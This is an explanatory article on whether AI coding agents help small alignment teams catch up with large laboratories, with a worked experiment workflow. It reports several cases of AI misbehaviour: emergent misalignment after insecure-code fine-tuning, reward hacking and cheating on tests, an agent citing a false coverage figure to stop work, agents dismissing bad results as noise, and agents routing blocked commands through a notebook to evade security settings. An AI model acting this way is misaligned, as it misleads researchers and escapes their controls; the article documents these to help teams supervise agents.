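# AI coding assistants and agents in small alignment teams

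## Small alignment teams, large laboratories and the coding tools they share

AI alignment research studies how to build AI systems that do what their developers and users intend, and how to detect the ones that do not. Some of this research is theoretical, and some consists of experiments on large language models, the text-producing systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. In these experiments, researchers train or question a model under controlled conditions and measure how it behaves. Nearly every step requires someone to write code, including preparing the data, starting the training, asking the questions, scoring the answers and drawing the graphs.

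Since 2024, language models have written a growing share of those programs. This especially affects small alignment teams, meaning groups of roughly one to ten people who do alignment research outside a large AI laboratory's engineering organisation, such as a nonprofit, part of a university department, or two fellows and their mentor. These teams have far fewer engineers than Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, whose models they often study, but they can now buy coding tools from those companies. The laboratories use the tools too, and *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report from Georgetown University, notes that their researchers often start working with a new model before its public release. It is therefore an open question whether the tools narrow the gap between small teams and the laboratories, widen it or leave it unchanged.

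### An experiment from idea to write-up

Suppose a team wants to find out whether a fine-tuned model becomes deceptive. Fine-tuning is extra training of a finished model on a comparatively small set of examples, usually to make it better at one job. The worry is that the model will also learn something else. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment of this kind, and one can follow it through the six steps of an empirical project: idea, design, code, runs, analysis and write-up.

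One simple research question is whether fine-tuning a model to write insecure programs changes its behaviour on subjects unrelated to programming.

Design means deciding what to train on, what to compare it with and what to count. The team took 6,000 programming requests and paired each with an answer that contained a security hole and no warning. For comparison, it trained other models on secure code, on examples that taught them to stop refusing harmful requests, and on the same insecure answers but with the user openly asking for them, for example for teaching purposes. In that last comparison the code is the same and only the apparent intent differs. Those models stayed well behaved, so insecure code alone cannot be the cause of the misbehavior.

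The team also needed scripts to build the datasets, launch the training, send the test questions, and collect and score the replies. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated each reply for harm from 0 to 100, and a similar automatic judge filtered out replies that made no sense.

Training involves chance, so a single run of an experiment is weak evidence. To see when the bad behaviour begins, Betley and colleagues trained an open model from Alibaba five times, each with a different random seed (which fixes the chance elements of a run), and tested a saved copy of the model, called a checkpoint, every ten training steps. They concluded from the results that stopping training early was unlikely to prevent the problem.

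Researchers often need many more runs than that. A sweep repeats one experiment with different settings to see how they affect the result. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) studied the same question with a sweep across seeds, model families, checkpoints and learning rates (how far each training step moves the model). In 71% of cases early stopping avoided the misbehaviour altogether, and the models kept on average 93% of their skill at the trained task. The tentative answer from the earlier runs did not hold up when more settings were varied. Coding tools help with the dull work of programming sweeps like this, but not with the expense of running them.

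Analysis showed that the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned replies to a selected set of questions 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. The fine-tuned model recommended illegal acts and asserted that AIs should enslave humans, and in separate tests it was more likely to deceive. Analysis also takes judgement beyond scoring. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, one model could give an otherwise harmless list that included a command for deleting a computer's files. Such a reply counted as coherent and misaligned under the usual scoring. Betley and colleagues decided that it only repeated the habit they had trained into the model, so they tightened the filter and checked the remaining replies by hand.

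The write-up came last. *Nature* received the paper in April 2025 and published it about nine months later, in January 2026.

### The engineering gap

Toner and colleagues divide AI research into the two jobs that drive it at most leading companies. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments and interpret unexpected results. Research engineers write the code for experiments, monitor runs for crashes, fix bugs and build datasets. The jobs overlap, and in a small team the same person usually does both.

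The insecure-code paper is a fair example of how such a team is staffed and funded, though with nine authors the team is larger than most. One author had no affiliation, and the others came from eight institutions. Five made the datasets, trained the models and ran the experiments. A grant from the foundation Open Philanthropy supported two authors, another took part through MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers to the field with mentors, and OpenAI donated computing credits. Public funding for this kind of work is modest. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced in February 2026 that its Alignment Project was funding 60 projects and that the total fund had reached £27 million, which is at most £450,000 per project on average.

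Small teams seldom own much hardware. They rent graphics processors, the chips that do most of the training, by the hour on remote machines. They reach the strongest models through an API, a paid connection that lets a program send text to a model on the company's computers and receive text back. Companies measure and bill this use in tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of a word. Coding tools use tokens too. Experiment compute is the processor time used to train and test the models in an experiment. It is separate from the processor time behind a coding agent, which writes and runs the scripts, and a team can have plenty of one but little of the other.

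An API also limits what outside researchers can study. OpenAI gives outsiders no access to GPT-4o's checkpoints, so Betley and colleagues studied the course of training in Alibaba's model, whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) anyone can download. OpenAI's own researchers did not have this problem in their follow-up, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which included experiments on "helpful-only" models that lack the usual safety training and that the company does not sell.

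A large laboratory has its own clusters, meaning thousands of processors wired together to work on one job, and it employs people whose whole task is to keep them and the internal tools running. Anthropic trains and serves Claude on four families of chips, each of which needs its own software. According to a transcript that the software developer Simon Willison made of the company's November 2026 video for investors, adding a new family used to take dozens of engineers months of work. That is several small alignment teams' worth of people on one piece of plumbing. (In 2026 Anthropic gave the job of moving to AMD chips to its own model Mythos, which got Claude running on them in three days.)

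The engineering gap is the difference between a small team and a large laboratory in how much working experiment code and infrastructure each can produce and run. A team that can write the code for a 500-run sweep in an afternoon but can pay for just 20 of the runs has closed only part of the gap.

People in the field were describing a shortage of engineers well before 2025. In *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers*, Jones (2021) reported from Anthropic that a lack of engineers was holding back the company's safety work, and that several other safety organisations felt the same. The release of GPT-3 in 2020 had made it possible to run safety experiments on a capable model, but these experiments required hundreds of thousands to millions of lines of custom code. Jones suggested that applicants consider whether they could, with a few weeks' work, add a feature to a major machine-learning library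 or fix a serious bug in one, which few alignment researchers could do at the time.

Others thought that the field had enough people but too few organisations to employ them. *There should be more AI safety orgs*, written when the evaluation group Apollo Research was new, estimated that the candidates rejected in Apollo's latest hiring round alone could staff a handful of new organisations. The two accounts are more compatible than they seem, because Jones was asking for seasoned engineers in a laboratory that could pay them, while Apollo was turning able people away because a young organisation can absorb only so many. In both cases, small teams were left short of staff.

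How much this hurt depended on the project. In an early 2025 guide to research workflow, Hughes and Perez distinguish a quick "de-risk" mode, in which a researcher only wants to know whether an idea is promising, from an extended project with shared code and long series of experiments. Ethan Perez, who works with Anthropic's alignment group, put about 75% of his own work in the quick mode, and he first tried out one well-known attack on language models in roughly 50 lines of code. A lone researcher could always write that much, so the gap between small teams and large laboratories opened in the extended projects. Researchers had begun to share tools for these projects before coding agents were any good. Hughes and Perez published two code repositories for newcomers to build on, and AISI had released Inspect, its framework for testing language models, as open source in April 2024.

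### The tools, 2024 to 2026

In 2024 the ordinary tools were completion, in which a code editor proposes the next few lines as the researcher types, and chat, in which the researcher pastes a question or an error message into a separate window and copies the answer back. Both are coding assistants, meaning language-model tools that suggest or edit code while a person directs each step. They saved researchers some typing and some searching through documentation, but the researcher still decided where each piece of code went, ran it, and found out what was wrong with it. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first of the "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Reasoning models made it worthwhile to hand over harder bugs. In *2025*, a review of that year, Willison (2025) recounts how nearly every other major laboratory followed OpenAI in releasing them.

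By early 2025 many researchers had moved to editors built around a model. The best known was Cursor, in which the assistant reads and edits the project's files directly, so researchers don't have to copy text between windows or re-explain the project with each question. Hughes and Perez called such help "basically mandatory" for empirical work.

A coding agent is a language-model system that writes, runs and corrects code over many steps without a person approving each one. Anthropic introduced Claude Code, an agent that works in the terminal (the window where programmers type commands), on 24 February 2025. Such agents were meant to take over the tedious loop of running a script, reading the error, changing a line and running it again, but the early ones needed so much correcting that it was doubtful whether they helped. Willison (2026), in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*,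 dates the change to November 2025, when Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 models came out and an agent's first attempt was generally right for the first time. This is one programmer's account, and he is not an alignment researcher, but others also spent that December trying out the new agents and started using them for real work in January.

An agent that can work unattended for an hour frees its user to start another, and in 2026 researchers began to run several at once, with one writing an evaluation, for example, while another looked for a bug in the training script. Researchers no longer had to wait for each agent to finish and spent much less time watching them, but they still decided what to do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and found that in a typical session people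 made most of the decisions about what to do and the agent made most of the decisions about how. Those sessions came from all sorts of occupations, but AISI's *Technical primer* of November 2026 describes a similar division in AI research: agents write and run code, repair infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Agents have largely taken over two of the six steps, code and runs. *The Engineering Foundations in Empirical AI Safety* adds that the human "author" of such code often becomes its reviewer and understands it only superficially.

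The newest arrangement, the autoresearch loop, also gives agents part of the design work. They repeatedly propose a method, run the experiment, read the score and try again. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe autoresearch as the open-ended optimisation of defined metrics. The main limitation is that a person must first supply a metric worth improving. Once they have, the loop works at a pace that is hard for a human to match. If each run takes five minutes on a single processor, it can complete nearly a hundred in a night.

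Reward hacking means raising a score in a way that defeats its purpose. Suppose the agents in a loop are asked to make the fine-tuned model less deceptive, and the score is the share of replies that an automatic judge marks as honest. They might train the model to answer everything with "I don't know", or to use a style of reply that the judge misreads. The score would improve, but the model would be useless or still deceptive. This is a practical danger, since AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in every one of its tests of models' hacking abilities. The usual safeguard is a held-out metric, a score computed on data the agents were not given, such as new questions written by somebody else.

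Laboratories and small teams both run such loops on alignment problems. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes agents working separately on ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception. The alignment team at the nonprofit Arcadia Impact runs its own loops. According to *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, the team has started to go through the logs and classify the ways the runs go wrong.

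## What it would mean for the engineering gap to narrow

Whether coding agents have narrowed the engineering gap depends on how one measures the gap and which part of a laboratory one compares the small team with.

### Ratio, difference and threshold

The engineering gap can be the ratio of the laboratory's output to the team's, or the absolute difference between them. Another measure, which doesn't involve the laboratory, is which projects the team can finish at all. This is a threshold, because each project needs a certain number of working experiments by a certain date.

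In an invented example, a team finishes one experiment a month and a laboratory group finishes ten. The team has a project that needs 12 experiments, but its grant runs out in six months, so without agents it would get halfway. The table shows what happens when agents speed up the team and the laboratory group by different amounts.

| | Team, per month | Laboratory group, per month | Ratio | Difference | Team's total in six months (12 needed) |
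|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 1 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Both three times faster | 3 | 30 | 10 | 27 | 18 |
| Team three times, laboratory six times | 3 | 60 | 20 | 57 | 18 |
| Team six times, laboratory three times | 6 | 30 | 5 | 24 | 36 |

If the team and the laboratory both become three times faster, the ratio between them stays the same and the difference triples, but the team can do a project it couldn't do before. If the laboratory becomes six times faster while the team becomes three times faster, the ratio doubles to 20 and the difference grows to 57, but the team can still finish that project.

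In the last row, the team's speedup is twice the laboratory's, so the ratio halves, but the difference is still far larger than the original 9. If the team speeds up by a factor *a* and the laboratory by a factor *b*, the ratio becomes 10*b*/*a*, which falls whenever *a* is larger than *b*. The difference becomes 10*b* − *a*. If the laboratory triples its speed, the team would have to become more than 21 times as fast to bring the difference below 9. The absolute difference will therefore almost certainly grow whatever the tools do for small teams, which makes it a poor test of whether the tools help. It matters mainly to people who worry about how much laboratories know that outsiders don't, since every extra experiment adds to that knowledge.

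The threshold depends only on *a*, and in this example any *a* of 2 or more is enough. The shortage of engineers that Jones described in 2021 looks mostly like a threshold problem, because a group that could not write the custom code could not do the experiments at all. But the threshold is a flawed measure because it treats the value of a project as fixed. A laboratory group running 60 experiments a month finishes the same 12 in six days, while the team needs four months. If both are working on the same question, the team will only confirm an answer the laboratory group already has, which can be useful but is probably not what the grant was meant to fund. Crossing the threshold is therefore most valuable for questions that the laboratories have not worked on.

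### Behind whom, or behind what

The "laboratory group" in the example could mean several things. The closest match for a small alignment team is a laboratory's own alignment group, which does the same kind of work. The laboratory's whole research staff is much larger, and many of its members work on capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do.

There is little reason to assume that productivity gains are the same for a laboratory's alignment group as for its whole staff. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) lists, among the gaps in the evidence, whether gains differ between safety teams and other teams. It recommends that companies start tracking this and suggests staff surveys as one of the easier ways. Until companies do, a figure for a laboratory's whole staff is only a rough guide to what its alignment group gains.

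The pace of AI capabilities also matters because it determines how long alignment researchers have to get results before AI systems reach the level at which those results are needed. Suppose that level was two years away at the old pace, which gave the team in the example time for 24 experiments. If agents make the team three times faster but also help double the pace of capabilities, the team has one year and can do 36 experiments, only 1.5 times as many as before. If the pace of capabilities also tripled, the team would be back at 24.

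AI can speed up a laboratory's researchers much more than it speeds up capabilities progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) starts from a finding by the evaluation nonprofit METR that capabilities at Anthropic advanced about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. Cotra infers that AI must be speeding up the company's researchers by much more than that, perhaps tenfold, because progress depends on more than labour. Someone who mistook the tenfold figure for the pace of capabilities would conclude that alignment researchers had a tenth of the old calendar time left, when the METR finding implies about half.

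Alignment work could also fall behind capabilities research if agents are worse at it. In *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, Wehner examines which areas of AI research will reach a tenfold speedup first. Wehner scored five safety areas and five capabilities areas on seven factors, such as how long the tasks are and how easily one can tell success from failure, and combined the scores into a weighted sum. Capabilities scored higher, at 6.45 against 5.21. Most of the difference comes from feedback, because a researcher trying to make training cheaper can see at once whether it worked, while a researcher in alignment theory mostly can't. Safety areas did better on one heavily weighted factor because a shortage of processors holds them back less. The scores are one person's judgements averaged with ratings from three language models, after about a week's work, and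 Wehner asks readers to take them lightly. However, Chan and colleagues independently raise the same concern that safety may be harder to speed up because it is harder to measure.

### The argument for narrowing

The case that coding agents help small teams catch up rests on five premises:

1. Small teams lag mainly for want of engineering labour.
2. Coding agents supply that labour.
3. Small teams can get agents comparable to the laboratories' at a price they can pay.
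4. They can check what the agents produce for less than the agents saved them.
5. Laboratories do not gain by a larger factor.

A reader who cares only about the threshold can drop the condition on laboratories' gains, because a project that has become feasible stays feasible however fast others progress. For the ratio, the condition as worded is slightly too weak, because it allows laboratories and small teams to gain by the same factor, which would leave the ratio at 10. The ratio falls only if laboratories gain by a *smaller* factor.

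One might expect that for two reasons. First, if small teams are shorter of engineers than of anything else, and laboratories are not, the same extra engineering labour should help the small teams more. Second, a team of three only has to coordinate among its own members. *Why Software Automation Is Hard*, an essay about programming in general, says that the idea of engineers getting ten times as much done is partly true for very small teams, but becomes less true as an organisation grows and its projects depend more on one another.

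*Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that, in science as a whole, free or cheap AI tools may give researchers at poorly funded institutions capabilities that only elite laboratories used to have. It also suggests that "self-driving" chemistry laboratories, where robots and AI systems design and run experiments, might let a small laboratory test compounds at a rate once reserved for major centres. The paper notes that the wider participation these tools could bring is so far theoretical.

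*I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI* gives the most concrete account of where the labour goes in alignment research. Its author worked on a small interpretability project, studying what happens inside trained networks. The team spent most of its time running sweeps on toy models, examining the graphs, and running more sweeps, because it had over 20 possible training objectives and other adjustments to try, too many for a single sweep. The author estimated that better tooling around existing models could speed up this work by three to five times, with many agents each doing a few rounds while people reviewed the most promising results. Two months later, the project had moved to real models, where each run took longer and the results were less clear, and the author lowered the estimate to 1.5 to 2 times.

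Hobbhahn (2025), in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, made a broader case for handing this kind of work to AI. He distinguished automating a pipeline, where people design the procedure and AI carries it out, from automating research itself, including coming up with the ideas. In April 2025 he thought many safety pipelines were already ready to be automated, such as building tests of a model's behaviour, attacking a model to find its weak points, or labelling the features that interpretability researchers find in it. He was much more sceptical about automating research. He also expected checking to be a problem, because automated researchers would produce thousands of proposals and people would have little time to understand each one before choosing. They would therefore need good metrics in advance.

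How much agent time a small team can afford depends largely on its funders. *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety* argues that funders should put $1 billion to $50 billion a year into AI safety over the next two to three years, and that paying for automated labour is the obvious way to spend the money quickly. If funders did this, even a three-person team could afford a great deal of agent time.

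### Parity and widening

The simplest argument for parity is that everybody buys the same agents, so everybody's output rises by about the same factor. Someone who believes this need not think that laboratories gain more, only that small teams are not especially short of engineering labour. Anthropic itself was short of engineers when Jones wrote. If laboratories and small teams both lack engineering labour, agents that supply it will help both, and the ratio of their output will stay roughly where it was.

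Another view is that engineering labour is not the main shortage anywhere. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) wrote in March that AI would almost fully automate well-specified technical work on most alignment tasks within 6 to 12 months. But he thinks the bottleneck is turning vague worries into precise questions and judging which questions matter. For example, researchers would need to define "deceptive alignment" (roughly, a model behaving well only for strategic reasons) precisely enough to write a test for it and trust that the test measured the right thing. Three of the five research agendas his team was following still lacked the right precise questions, by their own account. He expected AI, as a brainstorming partner, to make this work about twice as fast, with no sudden jump within 18 months.

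If Africa is right, the engineering gap could close almost completely and small teams might still not produce a larger share of the important results. He advises funders to stop paying for implementation capacity and to invest in researchers with good judgement and the infrastructure they need to use it. This could help or hurt a small team, depending on its strengths. A team of four with an unusually good question would be at less of a disadvantage than its headcount suggests, but a team whose main strength was fast coding would lose that advantage because other teams could buy the same speed with a subscription.

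Goldhaber and Hoogland (2025), in *Building AI Research Fleets*, doubt that buying agents is enough to make good use of their labour. They describe an "institutional overhang", meaning that AI systems have improved faster than organisations have learned to work around their weaknesses. Besides their infrastructure teams, laboratories already had standard workflows and engineers who move between projects, and they were building on these to automate research on a large scale. In Goldhaber and Hoogland's view, alignment groups must reorganise to stay relevant. They recommend fairly modest steps, such as keeping documentation up to date, putting all the code in one repository so that an agent can read it, and making one person responsible for automation. Their view of how an organisation's size affects automation is in tension with that of *Why Software Automation Is Hard*. Large organisations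 have more people to coordinate, but they also have people whose job is coordination, and finding out which matters more for AI research requires measurement.

The argument that the gap will widen is that small teams will not get comparable agents. In *Model access for third-parties*, Nardo (2026) expects the best publicly available models to trail the best internal ones by three to six months, and argues that the same delay will put outsiders at a growing disadvantage. Let *U*(*T*) be the factor by which the best internal model speeds up research at time *T*, and suppose outsiders use models that are *d* months older. The laboratory's advantage is then *U*(*T*)/*U*(*T* − *d*). If *U* grows exponentially, this ratio is constant. For example, if *U* doubles every six months, a three-month delay always gives the laboratory an advantage of about 1.4 times. If *U* grows faster than exponentially,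 so that each doubling takes less time than the one before, the ratio keeps rising even though the delay stays the same.

Nardo illustrates this with figures from a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project. In the forecast for June 2028, the best internal model speeds up software research 2.8 times, while outsiders, who get access three months later, get a speedup of roughly 2 times. The figures are 84 and 9 by February 2029 and 1,700 and 84 by May 2029, so the laboratory's advantage grows from a factor of 1.4 to about 20 in under a year. Nardo expects these figures to overstate the gap because outsiders will often do work that AI speeds up less than software. In July 2026 Nardo thought that access was still nearly equal but that outsiders could lose it soon. One reply to the post adds that a leading company may restrict its best models to fewer and fewer of its own employees, and that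 even its alignment group could then lose access.

Laboratories can also increase their lead by getting more out of their tools. Cotra estimates a tenfold effect at Anthropic, which she compares to a "time warp bubble" in which the company's researchers live through ten days for each day outside. Her estimate is for the company's overall progress and doesn't address small teams. If a laboratory's alignment group gained that tenfold speedup while the team in the invented example gained only a threefold one, the ratio between them would rise from 10 to about 33.

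Even if the gap widens, small teams may be able to take on projects that were once too large for them. In Nardo's figures for February 2029, an outside team with a three-month-old model works nine times faster than it would without AI. At that speed, it could finish projects that no team of its size would have attempted in 2024, even while being further behind the laboratories than ever before.

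## How a small team hands an experiment to coding agents

A small team's gains from coding agents depend partly on how it divides the work with them. A hypothetical experiment, small enough for two fellows to finish in a few days, illustrates where the researcher still has to step in.

### From plan to figure

The two fellows want to know whether a model fine-tuned on insecure code, as in Betley and colleagues' study, stays honest if the training data also contains ordinary conversations.

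The team begins with a written plan that states the question, the comparison, the measure and the expected result. In *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows*, Hughes and Perez suggest asking at this stage whether the result would be worth knowing and whether the experiment changes too many things at once. Before writing any code, the agent explains how it understands the task and asks about anything unclear. Claude Code has a planning mode for this. In *My week using Claude Code*, haewonc, a researcher who works on models of protein structure, uses it to catch misunderstandings before the agent writes a full implementation.

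The fellows settle on four training sets of 6,000 examples each. Conversations make up 0%, 10%, 25% or 50% of each set, and insecure code makes up the rest. With two learning rates and four random seeds, that makes 32 runs. Each trained model will answer the same 200 questions, and a second model will judge whether each answer is deceptive. The fellows must define "deceptive" themselves. If they do not say whether a refusal counts, the agent will decide, and they may not notice.

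Next, the agent builds a minimal pipeline with one script to assemble the data, one to train a model and one to question it and score the answers. A commenter on Hughes and Perez's guide recommends a separate script for each slow step, so that the researcher can inspect what one step produced before starting the next. This inspection is hard to delegate to the agent. *MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice*, a fellow's account of the MATS programme from January to March 2026, describes Claude declaring datasets good after only searching them for likely keywords. The fellow had Claude write a small viewer that showed the training conversations in colour, which made them easier to read.

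Before paying for 32 runs, the fellows do a cheap trial. The same commenter often trains a billion-parameter model on a single processor, which can give a signal within minutes, and guesses the cost and speed beforehand to catch large discrepancies early. The agent can fix crashes by itself, but the fellows need to check that the numbers make sense. A model trained only on insecure code should lie more often than the original model. If it doesn't, there may be no effect to study in the sweep. A very small model might not show the effect, though, so the trial is worth repeating once at full size.

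For some researchers, this first test is the step that agents have changed most. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, an academic whom Willison (2026) quoted in February, used to build a rough version himself or ask a student to run one. With Claude Code and a few days of processing, he could now get a first answer without taking up anyone else's time.

To launch the sweep, the agent changes the training script to accept different settings and writes a second script to start all the runs. If each run takes half an hour on one processor, the sweep takes eight hours on two processors or half an hour on 32, and uses 16 processor-hours either way. With the faster sweep, a team can see its results and run another sweep the same day. The MATS fellow started with overnight sweeps, then switched to 32 processors for half an hour and made much faster progress.

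In a later edit to the retrospective, the fellow recommends Modal for renting many machines at once, which used to be a nuisance. Modal runs a Python function on rented processors and makes it easy to use about 50 of them at a time. It costs roughly 1.5 times as much as RunPod, which the fellow had used before, but needs almost no setup. The fellow also advises making the agent ask permission before it deletes files or uploads code, which matters more when nobody is watching it.

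While the sweep runs, the agent reads the logs and restarts any run that crashes. If the scripts save each reply as it arrives, a restarted run can continue from where it stopped. Runs that finish with meaningless results are more of a problem. A learning rate that is too high can make a model produce gibberish, which the judge might well mark as "not deceptive", making a broken model look like a success. The fellows should therefore decide in advance which runs to exclude, perhaps those in which more than a tenth of the answers are incoherent, and have the agent list every exclusion.

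An unsupervised agent may be too quick to dismiss poor results as noise. The MATS fellow describes Claude reporting that an evaluation had scored two out of four and that the other two were probably noise. The fellow could supervise two experiments at a time, with a third or fourth agent doing small pieces of analysis. When the fellow tried four full experiments at once, all four had critical logical flaws.

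Plotting is now the easiest part to hand over. The scoring script writes a file with one line for each reply, including the settings that produced it, and the agent draws the graph from that file. The MATS fellow kept one plotting script that produced an interactive web page, and Claude edited the script on request. In the invented experiment, the fellows ask for a separate point for each seed, because an average could hide one run that is very different from the others.

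Suppose the graph shows deception falling steadily as the share of conversations rises. The fellows can now ask an agent to check whether the pattern holds at both learning rates and which questions still produce lies. haewonc estimated that writing one such analysis by hand would take two hours, and found that being able to check any small question almost immediately made the work more rigorous. But the requests had to be precise. When haewonc wanted to know which settings maximised a certain gap, he or she specified in the prompt that the gap should stay above 0.1 for more than 50 consecutive steps, because "maximise" could have meant several things.

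When analysis takes little effort, it is also easier to find patterns that are not there. If the fellows ask 20 independent questions and use the usual 5% threshold for significance, chance alone will give them at least one "finding" 64% of the time. They need to record their original question and use new runs to test anything they discover later.

The existing data can't answer the most important follow-up question. Every training set has 6,000 examples, so the one that is half conversation has only 3,000 examples of insecure code. The model may be more honest because it saw less insecure code, in which case the conversations did nothing. To find out, the fellows need to train on 5,400, 4,500 and 3,000 insecure examples with nothing added, which takes another 24 runs with the same learning rates and seeds. The agent can launch these runs in minutes once somebody has thought of the problem.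 It might propose them if asked, but the fellows should not count on that.

*Deliberate Epistemic Uncertainty* describes a real experiment of about this size, in which the human author deliberately limited their involvement. The experiment tested whether a model is more likely to report a planted bad instruction when told that its inputs could be part of a test. Claude Code reduced a broader proposal to four conditions, with and without the warning and with and without the planted instruction. It then ran 50 advisory tasks under each condition on two models, for a total of 400 runs, and used eight more agents to score the replies. The experiment took about a day, including roughly two hours of the person's time.

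With the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 clearly identified the problem in 100% of cases, up from 90%, and GPT-4o did so in 82%, up from 52%. GPT-4o therefore gained more on this headline score, by 30 percentage points to Claude's 10. Claude Code also wrote nearly all of the article, which concludes that the effect was much larger for Claude. That conclusion matches a stricter score, which required the model to say that somebody had planted the instruction. On that score, Claude rose by 28 points and GPT-4o by 10. A fault in the data also affected 68% of the runs, and only one of the eight scoring agents flagged it. The result may still be right, but reading only the conclusion would give a mistaken idea of it.

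### Developer agents and experimenter agents

*You and Your Research Agent* (October 2025), by Mark Bissell, Michael Byun and Daniel Balsam of the interpretability company Goodfire, helps explain why agents are much better at writing experiments than at judging them. A developer agent builds or repairs software, which should be efficient, robust and easy to maintain. An experimenter agent tries to find something out, and its output is a completed experiment with valid and informative conclusions. The same model can do both jobs, but most agents are built for the first. There is far more public training data on good software than on good experiments, more customers want software, and most benchmarks measure it.

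A developer agent that adds a feature can run the project's tests and keep correcting its code until they pass. In *Vibe Coding*, Bau (2025), an interpretability researcher, describes letting Claude Code expand a fractal-drawing web page from 780 lines to more than 13,600, and resolving to stop reading the code in detail. Without automatic tests, the agent came back every five minutes with something that didn't work. With them, it could work for about 30 minutes and return with something much better.

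Bau then found that the agent was good at producing bad solutions that passed the tests, so his second rule was to test the tests. One technique was to measure which lines of code the tests ran. The agent's first attempt at this wrongly reported that they covered 100% of the code, and when debugging became difficult, the agent kept citing that figure as a reason to stop. Bau had tried the page only on a Mac, and even the improved tests didn't catch a problem that left one reader's PC showing a black screen.

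Unlike a fractal viewer, most research questions do not come with a right answer. In the invented experiment, a test can confirm that the half-and-half training set contains 3,000 conversations, or that the scoring script can handle an empty reply. These tests are worth having, and an agent can write them in a minute. But no test can show that the 200 questions measure deception, or that the fall in the graph came from the conversations. Goodfire adds that an agent has no equivalent of a passing test for deciding when to accept a negative result and when to keep trying. Its agents tended towards optimism and sometimes mistook an obvious bug for a breakthrough. The company uses a second agent as a critic, which can catch some of these errors.

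Tidy version control also carries over only partly from software development to research. Software developers record each change as a "commit", and they can usually learn what they need for the next one from the current code. Research depends more on information that isn't in the code, such as an idea that failed last month or a doubt raised in a chat channel. A new agent session that can see only the final scripts may propose the failed idea again. In *Deliberate Epistemic Uncertainty*, the person and the agent therefore kept their discussions in text files, with summaries for the next session to read, but setting up this system took more work than the research itself.

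Some habits that would look sloppy in software development are useful in experiments. Hughes and Perez recommend a dated folder for each experiment, with its scripts numbered in the order they ran, and tell researchers not to worry about duplicating code between folders. Developers would normally merge the duplicates, but keeping an unchanged copy of the code with each experiment makes it easy to reproduce a graph exactly if a reviewer asks about it months later.

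Goodfire's main practical lesson was to give agents a live notebook. A notebook is a document made of blocks of code that a researcher runs one at a time, with the results shown under each block. Anything already loaded stays in memory between runs. An agent that works with ordinary scripts may spend several minutes loading a model, hit a trivial error and have to start again, whereas in a notebook it can correct one block and continue. Goodfire also found that agents working with scripts left behind many nearly identical files, while a notebook kept an experiment's code, graphs and notes together.

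The company built an agent called Scribe around this idea, and released a basic version of the notebook connection with a set of interpretability tasks to try it on. In an early trial, staff gave Scribe a model trained on DNA, a tool that separates the model's internal activity into many "features", and the genome of the bacterium *E. coli*. They asked it only to find features that matched known biology. Scribe picked out one that responds to ribosomal RNA. The result is encouraging, but human researchers had already found and published that feature, so the staff could recognise it as a right answer.

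The MATS fellow took the opposite view of notebooks, finding Claude "very bad" at them and seeing little point in using one without intending to review the plotting code each time. The two accounts probably differ because of the tools. Goodfire complained that many agents could only edit a notebook file and left the user to run it, so it built a connection that let the agent run the blocks itself. By June 2026, this kind of connection was becoming an ordinary product. Talk Python To Me's *marimo pair* (2026) presents a tool that lets a coding agent work inside a running notebook, with access to everything in the notebook's memory.

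Hughes and Perez warn that live notebooks are notorious for bugs that appear when someone runs the blocks out of order, and an agent can do that as easily as a person. Agents can also use notebooks to get around security settings. Goodfire saw agents try to install software, get blocked, and then find that they could send the same command through the notebook. A team that gives an agent a notebook needs to restrict what the notebook can do, or run it on a machine where damage would not matter.

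Running several agents on the same task is more useful for experiments than for software. If five agents build the same feature, at least four agents' work is wasted, but five agents working on the same open question may try different approaches, and Goodfire counts agreement among them as useful replication. However, a more recent account from Arcadia Impact, *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* (August 2026), found that independent reruns settled on the same strategies and the same failures. Agreement among five copies of one model is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among five people, and a different model or method would be a better check.

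Goodfire also argues that unreviewed experiments do less harm than unreviewed software. If nobody understands a program, its owners have to keep using agents to change it, but people can ignore an unread experimental result as long as nobody builds on it. When each sweep determines the next one, an unchecked mistake can misdirect weeks of work.

### Shared code and code that agents can use

The right amount of engineering depends on how far along a project is. In their quick "de-risk" mode, Hughes and Perez use a notebook and skip documentation and most code review. They add structured scripts, tests and reviews once an experiment becomes expensive or several people depend on the code, because a single bug can then force them to repeat days or weeks of runs. Moving the code out of the notebook often exposes bugs. Agents should make the move easier, since reorganising working code is a software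 development task.

Hughes and Perez's two shared repositories give each project existing code to start from. Hughes and Perez were piloting them with the fellows whom Perez and other Anthropic researchers mentored in the early 2025 MATS cohort. The first, safety-tooling, contains code that nearly every language-model experiment needs, such as code for sending many requests to a model at once and for starting and tracking fine-tuning jobs. A project can include it as a component without adopting its coding standards. The second, safety-examples, is a template that a new team copies and changes.

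In the invented experiment, the fellows could take the code for fine-tuning and questioning the models from safety-tooling, so their agent would have to write only the new parts. They would also have fewer bugs to find themselves than if the agent wrote everything from scratch, because other teams have already used the shared code and found some of them. However, a bug in a shared repository can affect every project that uses it.

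Agents have trouble with the specialised packages that alignment researchers use. Their training data includes an enormous amount of code written with PyTorch, the standard library for training neural networks, and in 2025 their mistakes with it were mostly small, such as using an option that a particular version lacked. With interpretability packages, they were often wrong about how the package worked overall. They had persistent trouble with NNsight, a package for reading and changing a model's internal activity, even when given working examples.

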